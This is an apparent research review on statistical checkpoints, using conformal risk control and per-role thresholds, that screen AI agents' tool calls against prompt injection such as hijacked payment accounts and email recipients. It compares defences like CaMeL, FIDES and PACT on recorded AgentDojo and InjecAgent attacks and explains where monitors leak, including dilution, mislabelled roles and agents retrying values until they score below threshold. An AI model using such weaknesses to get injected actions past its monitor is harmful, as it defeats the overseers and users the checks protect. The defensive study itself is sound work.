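When the attacker targets accounts, a share bq of all accounts are violations that get through, which is K times the average. When the attacker targets content, that share is zero. A guarantee of at most α for accounts has to hold in the first case, so the controller must keep the average at or below α/K, which equals αp because accounts make up a share p = 1/K of the arguments. With K = 8, a 1% limit on accounts requires a 0.125% limit on the average.

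This caution worsens the controller's performance even when nobody attacks accounts, because the averages it receives don't distinguish that safer situation from the other one. A controller that also receives the roles can do at least as well, since it can always ignore them and use only the averages.

Certifying the smaller budget also takes more data. In the company's log, accounts make up 2.5% of arguments, so a 1% limit on accounts requires an aggregate budget of 0.025%. If each call counts as one case, certifying that budget under the rule requires at least 3,999 calls, and the company has 1,000. Its 200 labelled accounts would be enough to set a separate threshold for accounts with a 1% budget.

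### How far the result reaches

In the published proof, bad and clean calls get scores from the same distribution, so the detector is no better than guessing. If 8% of calls are bad and the smaller budget allows violations to get through on at most 1% of accounts, the controller can release only one call in eight. It then blocks seven-eighths of the harmless calls along with the same share of the bad ones.

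The argument holds as long as the scores don't depend on which role the attacker changed, even if they separate bad calls from clean ones perfectly. With a perfect detector, the controller could meet the smaller budget by blocking only the bad calls, so the missing information about the role wouldn't cause it to block any harmless ones. The detector's quality doesn't change how far the budget must shrink, but it determines how many harmless calls the controller must block to meet that budget.

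The construction also gives every call the same length and the same number of arguments with the rare role, so it covers dilution inside a call. The reasoning extends to calls without the role if the controller can't distinguish them from the others. A real checkpoint usually can, because it receives the tool's name, which shows whether the call is a payment, before it computes any score.

The limit applies to controllers that discard information the company already has. The reviewers of the log labelled each named argument separately, so the company can count the hijacked accounts from the labels. The theorem therefore allows conformal risk control to protect accounts if the user defines the loss on accounts.

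Fan and colleagues prove a related, non-statistical result about fixed rules. They consider a monitor that marks each tool as sensitive or not, and blocks the whole call to a sensitive tool if any argument comes from a source below a required level of trust. In the emailed summary example, the honest call takes the body from the web page and the recipient from the user, while the attack takes both from the page. The monitor blocks both calls if email is marked as sensitive and allows both if it isn't, whereas a separate rule for each argument can block only the attack.

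When Fan and colleagues supplied the correct source of every value, their argument-level monitor made no mistakes on test suites built around such calls, while whole-call monitors blocked legitimate calls, let attacks through, or both. The advantage was smaller when software had to work out the sources and roles. In AgentDojo, with the three strongest of five models, the monitor stopped every attack and the agents completed 38% to 46% of their tasks. At the same level of security, that was 8 to 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL, a defence that separates planning from untrusted data. On 20 real tools, the software correctly assigned 87% of roles and 77% of sources. A company that wants to protect accounts separately first has to recognise them, and some tools will have arguments whose role is unclear.

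### Measurements on recorded attacks

Rahman and colleagues examined whether dilution appears in practice. They recorded agents under attack, then applied different checkpoints to the recordings. One checkpoint used conformal risk control with a 10% budget and a single loss for each call, averaged over the call's arguments. They tested whether it would keep violations among target arguments, such as accounts and recipients, below 1%.

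With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it let through violations in 10.5% of target arguments. The detector was the stronger of the two they tried, the one with access to the attacker's text, so a weak score doesn't explain the result. But the figure comes from a single split of the data. A separate analysis with the same 10% budget averaged the results over 20 splits and found lower rates for most models:

| Model | Target violations, single split | Target violations, average of 20 splits |
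|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 1.1% |

All six averages are above 1% but well below the 10% budget for the whole action. Even the 10.5% is far below the worst case that the bound allows, which would be that low only if targets made up 95% of all arguments. If they made up a quarter, the bound would allow 40%. The models are also older than current ones, and Debenedetti and colleagues describe the attacks that came with AgentDojo as relatively simple, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed against a current agent.

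The result on InjecAgent was much worse. With GPT-4o-mini and the same 10% budget, the checkpoint let through every target argument that an attacker had changed, even though the violations it let through made up only 2.9% of all arguments.

These two numbers imply that at most 2.9% of the arguments were attacked targets. The total harm in the data was probably below the budget, as in the example with 50 hijacked accounts. If so, the rule worked as designed when it set a threshold that blocked nothing. A company with ordinary traffic could easily get the same result, because attacks on its agents would be much rarer than in a test suite.

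Research on other systems shows that the gap between an average and its worst part can be small or very large. Zhong and colleagues audited forecasts for Alzheimer's disease that were meant to include the true outcome 90% of the time overall. The standard method did so 83% of the time for patients with a high score on a scale of dementia severity, and 89% of the time for those with a low score on a common memory and reasoning test.

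Akhtar and Tanveer found larger gaps in an image-classification system that runs one model first and runs others only when the first has low confidence. With a single cut-off for all images, the returned set contained the true label 90% of the time on average over ten datasets. On the worse of the two routes (one model or several), the average was only 62%, and the rate was between 30% and 37% on three of the datasets.

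The bound also limits how many images can take a route that fails often. With an overall failure rate of 10%, a route that fails 63% to 70% of the time can contain at most about 14% to 16% of the images, so on those three datasets it must be the longer route. If a tenth of the images took it, they accounted for roughly two-thirds of all the failures. Failures are concentrated there because the system sends an image down the longer route when the image is hard to classify.

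Violations in tool calls are similarly concentrated in accounts and recipients, because attackers deliberately target the arguments they gain from changing. The AgentDojo figures show that a detector can still catch most of these violations under a loose aggregate budget, but the budget doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Is it fair to compare a 10% budget with a 1% limit?

The checkpoint in these experiments had a budget of 10% for the whole action, but Rahman and colleagues judged it against a 1% limit on targets. A rule with a budget ten times as large will let more harm through. On average, the checkpoint kept target violations below the 10% it was calibrated for. The main comparison on AgentDojo therefore can't separate the effect of dilution from the effect of a looser budget.

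The checkpoint with a single loss per call blocked or changed 16.4% of harmless arguments, compared with 30.6% for the one that calibrated each role separately. The second checkpoint's lower violation rate may therefore come partly from being stricter.

Two further results from Rahman and colleagues partly answer the objection. When they varied the aggregate budget with GPT-4o, target violations stayed above the 1% limit while the checkpoint met its aggregate budget. They also compared controllers given only aggregates with controllers given roles, holding both to the 1% limit on targets. As the theory predicts, the aggregate controllers either exceeded the limit or completed far fewer tasks. A strict enough aggregate budget can therefore protect targets, but it also blocks a lot of work.

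The objection applies less to the InjecAgent result, because the rate among attacked targets was about 34 times the overall rate in the same run, and that ratio doesn't depend on the budget. Under a 1% aggregate budget, the checkpoint would have had to block something, but if attacked targets made up the full 2.9% of arguments, about a third of them could still have got through. Holding the rate among attacked targets to 1% would take an aggregate budget of 0.029%, which the rule can't certify with fewer than about 3,450 labelled cases.

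## Would a different loss for the whole action solve the problem?

A different loss can protect a rare argument, but each option has a drawback. The company can count a call as failed if any violation gets through, which removes dilution within calls but not across them. It can give rare arguments more weight, which removes dilution both within and across calls if the weights are large enough, but this requires enough labelled examples of each rare role. It can also set a limit for each role and use the strictest resulting threshold. This fully protects accounts, but it also applies their threshold to every other argument.

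### Failing a call for any violation

Instead of averaging over a call's arguments, the company can give a loss of 1 to any call in which at least one violation gets through. The loss of call i is then the largest loss among its arguments,

$$L_i(\tau) = \max_j \ell_{ij}(\tau),$$

where $\ell_{ij}(\tau)$ is 1 if argument j is a violation with a score at or below τ, and 0 otherwise. This loss is monotone, so the ordinary rule applies. In their 2022 preprint, Angelopoulos and colleagues cover losses of this form. They take the largest loss over all the ways an attacker might alter one input.

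Dilution across calls remains. With a 1% budget, all 10 permitted failures in 1,000 calls could be hijacked payments, or 5% of the accounts.

The company can avoid this by calibrating payments separately. A hijacked account always makes its payment fail, so if at most 1% of payments fail, at most 1% of accounts are hijacked. The checkpoint can identify payments by the tool's name, so it doesn't need to know the arguments' roles.

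The drawback is that a trivial violation counts as much as a stolen payment. Suppose the log contains no hijacked accounts, but injected text has added an advert to 30 message bodies. If the loss is averaged over arguments, the 30 losses total 3.75, so the rule's result is about 0.5% and the checkpoint allows everything. If any violation fails the whole call, the losses total 30, and the rule allows at most nine of the 30 calls through.

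The threshold must then be below the tenth-lowest score among the altered messages. Honest messages often resemble the text the agent has just read, so many of them score high and the checkpoint blocks them too. It may also block honest account numbers that appear only in an email. Calibrating on payments alone doesn't solve this. With 200 payments and a 1% budget, only one may fail, so a single altered payment reference uses up the budget.

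### What it costs to protect every part at once

A study of radiotherapy planning shows how serious the drawbacks of this kind of protection can be. In *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) used a model to predict the radiation dose throughout the bodies of patients with head-and-neck cancer. They put an interval around the predicted dose in every voxel, a small cube of the scan. A patient corresponds to a tool call and the voxels to its arguments. They used ordinary conformal prediction and scored each patient by the largest error in any voxel.

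The study used 50 patients for calibration and another 50 for testing, over 25 random splits, with a target of 90%. In 91% of patients, the intervals contained the true dose in every voxel. But the intervals' median width was between 44 and 56 gray, depending on the region, on a scale from 0 to 80. The model's average error was only 2.5 gray.

A more lenient score ignored the worst tenth of each patient's voxels and gave intervals about 18 gray wide. It guarantees only that, with 90% probability, at least 90% of a patient's voxels are covered. Brodeur and colleagues warn that dilution could still occur, with good coverage elsewhere masking poor coverage of a vital organ. This didn't happen in their data, where average coverage was above 93% in every region.

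They also kept the strict score but calibrated three regions separately. The median width fell from 45.5 to 24.8 gray in the areas to be irradiated and from 56.1 to 36.5 gray in the organs at risk. In the rest of the body it stayed at 43.9 gray. The largest errors had apparently come from the rest of the body, and the single threshold had widened the intervals everywhere else. Similarly, if altered messages and account numbers share a threshold, the altered messages can determine it.

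### Giving rare arguments more weight

Let a be the amount that a hijacked account adds to the loss of its call. If payments make up a share c of the calls and each has one account, hijacked accounts contribute caV to the average loss, where V is the share of accounts hijacked. An average of at most α therefore gives

$$V \le \frac{\alpha}{c\,a} .$$

In the company's log, c is 1/5. To keep V at 1% with a 1% budget, a must be 5, so the account needs a weight of 40 in an average over eight arguments. Accounts make up a fraction p = 1/40 of all arguments, so the required weight is 1/p.

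A weight based on danger alone may be too small. If the company gives the account ten times the weight of any other argument because it considers it ten times as important, a hijacked account adds 10/8 to the loss, and 4% of accounts can still be hijacked.

If every role r has the weight $1/p_r$, the prevalences cancel:

$$\sum_r p_r \cdot \frac{1}{p_r}\, V(r) = \sum_r V(r) \le \alpha .$$

The 1% budget now limits the sum of the roles' violation rates, so no single role's rate can exceed 1%. This is stricter than necessary, because violations in message text count toward the same 1%.

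The weights also raise B, the largest possible loss, which the rule adds to the calibration total. If each argument is a case, a hijacked account has a loss of 40. With 8,000 arguments, the smallest certifiable budget is 40/8,001, or 0.5%, the same as for the 200 accounts on their own. In general it is about 1/(np), where np is the number of arguments with the rare role. Weighting therefore doesn't reduce the number of labelled accounts the company needs.

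The rarest role also determines B for all the other roles. If 10 of the 8,000 arguments were passwords, each would have a weight of 800, and the smallest certifiable budget would be about 10%. With a 1% budget, the checkpoint would have to block everything, including accounts and messages, which have plenty of data.

Rescaling the weights to keep the loss between 0 and 1 undoes some or all of the protection if the budget stays the same. In the next table, each call is a case, and the weights are 40 for accounts and just over 1 for everything else. The last column gives the lowest limit on hijacked accounts that 1,000 labelled calls can support at any budget.

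| Loss for a call | Added by a hijacked account | Most accounts hijacked, 1% budget | Lowest possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over arguments | 0.125 | 40% | 4.0% |
| 1 for any violation | 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Inverse-prevalence weights | 5 | 1% | 0.6% |
| Same, largest weight set to 1 | 0.125 | 40% | 0.6% |
| Same, weights in each call sum to 1 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 0.6% |

Rescaling leaves the last column unchanged, so a user who rescales the weights can restore the protection by shrinking the budget to match.

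The company must use separate data to set the weights before calibration, because the proof assumes the loss is fixed in advance. The right weights also depend on the mix of calls. If payments dropped from one call in five to one in ten, the limit on hijacked accounts would double to 2%.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) handles a changing mix of subgroups by reweighting the calibration data for each new input. A classifier estimates the probability that the input belongs to each subgroup, and calibration cases from more probable subgroups get more weight. If the classifier is certain, only cases from one subgroup count, which amounts to calibrating on that subgroup alone. The guarantee depends on how accurate the classifier's probabilities are.

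### Several limits and one threshold

The 2022 preprint also shows how to control several risks at once. The user gives each loss its own budget, calculates a threshold for each, and applies the most cautious one (the lowest, for a checkpoint). This works because each loss is within its budget on average at its own threshold, and lowering the threshold further can't increase that loss. However many losses there are, the method needs no correction for multiple testing, because each guarantee is a separate statement about an average.

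The company could limit violations to 1% among accounts and 10% among message texts. On average, at most 1% of accounts would then fail, however rare payments are. Conformal risk control can therefore protect a rare argument with a single threshold, and the failure in the company's log comes from the loss it chose. Even unscaled inverse-prevalence weights are a counterexample to Rahman and colleagues' claim that any loss for a whole action with a single threshold can still dilute failures in one role.

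They also count single-threshold defences among the controllers that have access only to averages, but a company can use role labels to set a single threshold. The company needs the labels only during calibration, because the checkpoint afterwards applies the same threshold to every argument.

With a single threshold, the role that needs the strictest limit restricts all the others. Suppose accounts need a threshold of 0.3, while message texts would be within their budget at 0.8. The checkpoint has to use 0.3 for both, so it blocks every honest message that scores between the two. A role with too little data causes a bigger problem. Ten labelled passwords are too few to support a 1% budget, so the rule for passwords blocks every password, and the single threshold then has to block every other argument too.

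In *MultiRisk*, Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a separate threshold for each of several scores. The system checks the scores in a fixed order, and the first one above its threshold decides what happens to the output. They tested this on answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, with 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing. Two scores measured different kinds of harmful content, and the third measured how improbable the text was. If any score was above its threshold, the system replaced the answer with a refusal.

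The method kept all three risks close to their budgets, averaged over ten random splits. The answers it released also scored lower on unhelpfulness, the quantity it was minimising, than those released by Learn then Test with a correction for testing several limits.

However, these budgets limit a different kind of loss than a checkpoint's budget does. A filter's loss counts only when the filter fires, and it measures how unhelpful the refusal is. Raising the threshold therefore lowers this loss, but it raises the loss at a checkpoint. For an agent that pays invoices, the same design would limit the loss from blocked payments but not from hijacked ones.

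*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) examines how separate checks on each stage of a system can guarantee a limit on the whole system's risk. Limits on the stages can be added to give a limit on the total. For example, if two stages each contribute accepted errors on at most 0.5% of all questions, the system's total is at most 1%. However, a 1% limit on the total still allows one stage to produce all the errors.

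### Four losses tested on recorded attacks

Rahman and colleagues compared four losses for whole actions on the recorded AgentDojo attacks, using the detector that had access to the attacker's text. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest of the six models' averages over 20 splits. Utility is the share of tasks that would still succeed if the checkpoint rejected every flagged call.

| Loss | Violations among targets | Utility |
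|---|---|---|
| Average over arguments | 1.1–5.0% | 23.6–34.3% |
| Weighted by risk | 0.6–3.2% | 14.7–32.6% |
| Weighted by inverse prevalence | 0.0–3.2% | 0.4–32.6% |
| Maximum risk | 1.1–21.2% | 23.3–43.0% |
| Separate threshold for each role | 0.0–0.3% | 9.4–14.9% |

Each of the four losses for whole actions exceeded the 1% limit on targets with at least one model. With one model, inverse-prevalence weights also reduced utility to 0.4%, so almost no tasks succeeded.

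The average loss seems to have been calibrated to a 10% budget for the whole action, although Rahman and colleagues describe all of these losses as calibrated to a 1% target budget. Its range, 1.1% to 5.0%, matches their separate analysis with the 10% budget, and they say elsewhere that they used that budget for such methods. The 1% therefore seems to be the limit they judged the results against. Even calibrating the average loss to 1% could have allowed about 8% of targets to fail, because targets made up only about 12% of the arguments.

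The other overshoots are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't list the weights or explain how they were scaled. With unscaled inverse-prevalence weights and a true 1% budget, the expected violation rate for targets can't exceed 1%, so a rate of 3.2% suggests a looser budget or rescaled weights. A very rare role, such as credentials, could explain the drop in utility to 0.4% if it made the largest possible loss too big for the calibration set.

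The 21.2% figure is the most puzzling. If "maximum risk" meant a loss of 1 for any violation, each call's loss would be at least as large as the average loss over its arguments. With the same budget and calibration data, the threshold could then be no higher than with the average loss, and violations could be no more frequent. The maximum loss must therefore have used a different scale or budget. Its high utility, up to 43%, also suggests a looser threshold.

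These four versions performed poorly in the comparison, but a different loss for the whole action might work better. The comparison also omits the rule that uses the strictest of several role thresholds. That rule would have the same 1% guarantee for targets as a separate threshold for each role. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement in the last row comes from measuring each role's loss separately and how much comes from giving each role its own threshold.

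## What does calibrating each role separately achieve, and what does it cost?

Calibrating each role separately keeps the average loss among accounts within its own budget, however rare accounts are, without applying their strict threshold to message texts. But each role needs enough labelled examples of its own, and the checkpoint blocks many harmless arguments. When Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on six language models, no attack got past the role thresholds. But the agents would have completed only 9.9% of their tasks if the checkpoint had rejected every flagged call, compared with 35.1% without a checkpoint.

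### One threshold for each role

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give every argument of every tool a role, such as target, credential or content.
2. Set a budget for each role, such as 1% for targets. A role that may carry any untrusted text can have a budget of 100%, which means no limit.
3. Sort the labelled arguments by role and compute a threshold for each role from its own arguments.
4. Merge dangerous roles that have too few examples into one group with a shared threshold.
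5. During use, allow an argument if its score is at or below its role's threshold. Otherwise, restore a trusted value if there is one, and if not, withhold the call or ask a person.

The third step applies the ordinary rule to a smaller calibration set. In the log with 50 hijacked accounts among 200, averaging over whole calls led the checkpoint to block nothing. A separate 1% budget for accounts allows only one violation through. The threshold is just below the second-lowest score among the hijacked accounts, so the checkpoint stops 49 of the 50.

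The fifth step can save a payment if the supplier's account is on file, because the checkpoint can restore that account and leave the amount, date and reference unchanged. If the account appears only in the email, the checkpoint has nothing to restore, and the payment has to wait for a person.

*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) proves that the expected-loss guarantee holds within each group when the user calibrates groups separately. If all the cases are exchangeable, those within any one group are still exchangeable once we know which group each case belongs to, so the ordinary proof applies inside the group. For the invoice agent, this means the chance that a new account is hijacked and gets through is at most 1%.

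### The method's ancestor

Statisticians call this grouping Mondrian conformal prediction. In the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the groups can depend on the input, the true answer, or both. Vladimir Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) is an early treatment for split conformal prediction.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) shows why grouping by the true answer can be necessary. With a single cut-off and a 90% target, the label sets for ImageNet photographs contained the right label 89.8% of the time overall, but 99.2% of the time for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

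Separate cut-offs fix this only if each class has enough calibration examples. With a 90% target, a class with fewer than nine examples has to appear in every set, whatever its score. A class with ten has a usable cut-off, but its true coverage has about an 11% chance of being below 80%.

An argument's role normally follows from the tool's description, so the checkpoint can select the right threshold before it computes a score. In this respect, roles are easier to handle than image classes, because the true class of a new photograph is unknown and the method has to compare each possible label with its own cut-off.

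### How many examples a role needs

A 1% budget for accounts requires 99 labelled accounts. One call in five in the company's log is a payment, so collecting 99 accounts takes about 495 calls on average. If payments arrive at random, 495 calls will be too few almost half the time, and the company needs about 570 to be 95% sure of having enough. If a password appears in one call in a hundred, collecting 99 passwords takes 9,900 calls on average.

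The calibration sets of Rahman and colleagues contained 145 to 531 targets per model, but only 0 to 22 of these were credentials. The smallest certifiable budget for credentials, averaged over 20 random splits, ranged from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, which had no credentials in some splits.

A cleverer rule wouldn't help much. Suppose a company has m labelled accounts, all harmless, and its rule therefore allows scores up to some threshold. If those accounts are shuffled together with one violation that scores below the threshold, the violation is the new case with probability 1/(m + 1). The labelled accounts are then all harmless, so the company uses the same threshold and lets the violation through. The risk is therefore at least 1/(m + 1).

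Aldirawi and Guo use this argument to show that if 1/(m + 1) exceeds the budget, every valid rule that makes no random choices must block everything when all its examples are harmless. If the rule also ignores the order of the cases and can choose any threshold in an interval, it must block everything whatever the data. The result doesn't cover methods that use data from other groups or outside information.

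Calibrating on the bare minimum number of accounts is also risky. With exactly 99 accounts and a 1% budget, the threshold must block every violation in the calibration set, so the lowest-scoring violation alone determines it. If a reviewer wrongly marks one low-scoring honest account as a violation, the checkpoint may block most payments. The true risk also varies a lot between calibration sets. With independent cases, enough violations and no tied scores, it exceeds 2% for about one calibration set in seven and 3% for about one in twenty.

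With a separate threshold for each role, other arguments no longer dilute the failure rate among accounts, but accounts that weren't attacked still can. If attackers change one account in 1,000, a checkpoint that allows everything has a risk of only 0.1%, well within the budget. Calibrating on attacked arguments alone, as Rahman and colleagues suggest, would avoid this dilution. But at one attack per 1,000 accounts, the company would need about 495,000 calls to collect 99 attacked accounts. It would have to use simulated attacks instead, and the guarantee would then cover real attacks only if they resembled the simulated ones.

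### Pooling rare roles

Rahman and colleagues pool the scarce credentials with targets and commands, the other dangerous roles. The pool is large enough for a 1% budget with every model. However, the guarantee covers the pool's average, so credentials are diluted in it just as accounts are in a whole-call average.

With GPT-4o, about 14 of the roughly 500 arguments in the pool were credentials. A 1% limit on the pool allows five violations in 500, and if all five involved credentials, about 36% of the credentials would fail. Calibrating on the 14 credentials alone could have supported a limit of 6.7%.

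This is true of every pool. Suppose a pool has N arguments, of which m have the rare role, and new traffic has the same mix. A pooled budget of α limits the rare role's rate to αN/m. The pool can certify α only if α is at least 1/(N + 1), and m is at most N, so

$$\frac{\alpha N}{m}\;\ge\;\frac{N}{(N+1)\,m}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

The last term is the smallest budget we could certify using only the rare role's data. Pooling therefore never gives a rare role a better distribution-free guarantee than its own data could.

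Pooling lets the checkpoint use a 1% budget without blocking every password. There were no credential violations in the tests, but only about 91 credentials were available across all six models, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is still about 3%.

A pooled guarantee would hold for each role if the roles behaved alike. Ding and colleagues prove an equivalent result for image classes whose scores have the same distribution. They use separate data to group classes with similar scores, and classes too rare to group get the cut-off calibrated on all images. Rahman and colleagues pool roles because those roles are dangerous, but that doesn't imply that passwords and email recipients have similar scores or are attacked equally often.

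The pooled guarantee can also fail to match the checkpoint's decisions. The pool is large only because it includes targets, yet the published algorithm sets a separate threshold for any role with enough data. If the checkpoint uses the pooled threshold only for credentials, the 1% guarantee is for a rule that the checkpoint never applies to the whole pool. The algorithm also uses the calibration counts to choose which roles to pool. The proof for separate groups assumes that the groups are fixed, so a company would be safer choosing them in advance, perhaps from an older log.

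Salem and colleagues use a hierarchy of groups instead of a single pool. Their system first compares a question's score with the threshold for its narrowest group, such as hard questions on one subject. If that group has no certified threshold, or the score is above the threshold, the system tries a broader group. The broader threshold applies only to questions that the narrower groups didn't accept. These tend to be harder than the broader group as a whole, so the threshold has to be calibrated on such questions too. Using fresh data at each level makes the guarantee exact but leaves less data for each threshold. Their default version reuses the same data, and its proof allows some extra risk.

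### All the budgets at once

A company may want to know that all roles are probably within their budgets with the one calibration set it has drawn. Rahman and colleagues provide this assurance by applying the binomial bound to each group, here a role, and dividing the permitted chance of failure among the groups. For 95% confidence across three roles, an equal split allows each bound a failure probability of about 1.67%, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%.

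If no violations get through, each group then needs 408 labelled arguments for a 1% budget, compared with 299 for a single group. A 1% budget would therefore be impossible for the model with 145 targets, because even a perfect detector could certify a budget no lower than about 2.8% for them. Rahman and colleagues also tried giving more of the permitted failure probability to groups where it would preserve more utility, but the unequal split did no better than an equal one.

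The binomial bound requires independent cases, and arguments from the same episode may not be independent. If the company's 200 payments came from 50 episodes with four payments each, one successful injection could change all four accounts in an episode. The company could keep one randomly chosen account from each episode, or count an episode as failed if any violation among its accounts gets through. Either way, it would have 50 cases, and the smallest budget it could certify on average would rise from 0.5% to about 2%.

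Rahman and colleagues counted every argument separately in their main results. Each episode in their data had at most one attacked argument per role, so violations of the same role did not cluster within episodes. But several harmless arguments from one episode could still make the calibration set look larger than it was.

### Six models on recorded attacks

The main comparison applied several defences to the same recordings of agents under attack. An attack counted as successful if the defence let through any dangerous argument with the attacker's value. The figures are averages over six models. The second and third columns give the share of tasks that would still succeed under each of two responses to a flagged argument.

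| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, calls rejected | Tasks completed, values restored | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Imitation of CaMeL | 1.0% | 22.0% | 27.2% | 44.8% |
| Imitation of FIDES | 2.1% | 22.2% | 27.5% | 30.4% |
| Imitation of PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| One loss for the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
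| Role thresholds | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The role thresholds were the only defence that stopped every attack, but they had the lowest utility whether the checkpoint rejected calls or restored values. They stopped the 2.1% of attacks that the imitation of PACT let through, but their utility was 17 percentage points lower than the imitation's with rejection and 7 points lower with restoration. A company sending large payments might accept that loss of utility, but it would not be worthwhile for an agent that books meeting rooms.

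The 30.6% rate of interference with harmless arguments would also be hard to tolerate. If it applied to the company's log of 8,000 arguments, it could mean about 2,400 false alarms. It is unclear which roles these would come from, because targets made up only about 12% of arguments in the test data. Either other roles had strict thresholds too, or the figure covers only some of the arguments.

It is also unclear which detector score produced the utility figures. Rahman and colleagues attribute the main comparison to the weaker score, which a company could use in practice. But the per-model utilities they report for the stronger score, which has access to the attacker's text, average to the same 9.9% and 25.2%. At least one description is probably wrong. If the figures belong to the stronger score, a company should expect lower utility.

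### Why almost no violations got through

With a 1% budget, the rule lets no calibration violations through if there are 145 targets, and at most four if there are 531. The threshold therefore has to be at or near the lowest violation score, where it also blocks many honest values.

This explains why the violation rates are low, but they are lower than the rule requires. If scores never tie and there are enough violations, the expected rate is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of violations that calibration lets through. The expected rate is therefore 0.7% for n = 145 targets and 0.9% for n = 531. The measured averages over 20 splits were 0.0% for five of the models and 0.3% for Llama 3.3 70B.

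Ties are probably the reason. AgentDojo has only 27 attacker goals, so the same attacker accounts and addresses appear many times and may get identical scores. Aldirawi and Guo show that such ties can leave much or all of a budget unused. With 531 targets, if six or more violations share the lowest score, the threshold must stay below that score, and no violations get through. A short list of candidate thresholds could have a similar effect. Real attacks would probably be more varied, so the rate could well be closer to the budget without meaning that the method had failed.

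Some of the zeros also come from a single split, where observing no violations is still consistent with a true violation rate of up to 2.1%, twice the budget.

### What the replay leaves out

The agents in these recordings received no message that the checkpoint had blocked anything. A live agent might look up the supplier's account in a trusted record and complete the payment, which would raise utility. It might also retry with slightly different values until one scored below the threshold. In live tests of FIDES, described below, agents received a message when a rule blocked a call and could continue with the task. Under attack in AgentDojo's workspace suite, they completed 64.0% of tasks with the rules on and 56.1% with them off.

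The models are also older and differ in how often attacks succeed. Without a defence, 57.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o but only 0.7% against Qwen2.5-7B. The role thresholds had very few successful attacks to prevent on Qwen2.5-7B, yet utility was only 9.9% when the checkpoint rejected flagged calls.

The table above is weak evidence about how the real systems compare, because the rival defences in it are imitations that use the same detector as the role thresholds. Rahman and colleagues did this to compare how finely each approach divides a call. Their imitation of PACT appears to have a single fixed threshold and no separate rules for roles, although roles are central to the original. When Fan and colleagues, who built PACT, removed the roles in a controlled test, utility fell from 100% to 40%. On InjecAgent, they found that PACT and their own version of CaMeL both blocked all 1,598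 malicious tool calls.

An account mislabeled as content also gets the looser content threshold and loses the guarantee for accounts. With a 2% budget, violations that got through made up 1.9% of targets when 10% of the role labels were wrong, and 4.5% when 30% were wrong. Linear interpolation gives a rate of about 2.3%, above the budget, at the 13% error rate of Fan and colleagues' software. But that software treats unclear arguments cautiously, so its errors may do less harm than random ones.

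Even with perfect labels, role thresholds check only the values in a call. They offer no protection if an injection makes the agent choose the wrong tool, skip a required step or do things in the wrong order. For example, an attacker could make the agent cancel a legitimate payment, and every argument in that call might be correct. Private data can also leak through an argument that the company considers low-risk.

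### Fixed rules about where data may go

Information-flow control is an older approach from computer security. Software labels each piece of data, for example as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from several pieces gets the least trusted of their labels. Fixed rules then limit which actions the data may reach, based on its label. CaMeL, FIDES and PACT apply this idea to language-model agents.

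*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, divides an agent between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but can't call tools. It returns values, such as an account number, and the system records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a rule written in code allows or denies the call. An injected instruction can change a value in the plan but can't add a payment.

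A weakness of this design is that the plan can't depend on what the tools return, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible. It keeps untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass to tools without reading. The model may open a variable, but its later decisions then count as untrusted, and the rules may block them. The planning model can also send a separate model a yes-or-no question about the text, which limits an attacker's influence to one bit of information.

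Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without rules and never against FIDES with the rules on. The FIDES result excludes three cases that the test suite counted as successes but Costa and colleagues rejected after inspecting them. The next table gives the share of tasks completed without any attacks.

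| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many banking tasks failed because the rules worked as intended. The user asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the rules blocked the payment once the agent had read the file. Better models reduce other failures. In the travel suite, FIDES completed 68% of tasks with OpenAI's o1 and 41% with GPT-4o. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also predicts that CaMeL will lose less utility as models improve at planning and writing code.

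PACT gives each role a minimum level of trust. FIDES and CaMeL can also apply rules to individual arguments. Costa and colleagues give an example of a FIDES rule that requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message, and CaMeL's rules can use the origin of each argument. Fan and colleagues present PACT's approach as an advantage over both systems, which they describe as judging whole calls. This criticism applies better to Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, where the rules did not check individual arguments, than to what FIDES can do.

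### What each approach guarantees

If the labels and rules are correct, information-flow control covers every call, even under new kinds of attack. It needs no labelled attacks and doesn't assume that future calls resemble past ones. CaMeL and FIDES can also protect the choice of tool, which PACT and role thresholds can't. FIDES blocks forbidden direct transfers of data, but someone watching the agent may be able to infer private information from the order of its actions.

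These systems don't quantify the harm that remains when a label is wrong, as PACT's source labels sometimes were on real tools. Calibrating a threshold does provide such a figure, because it counts all violations among the labelled calibration cases, whatever their cause.

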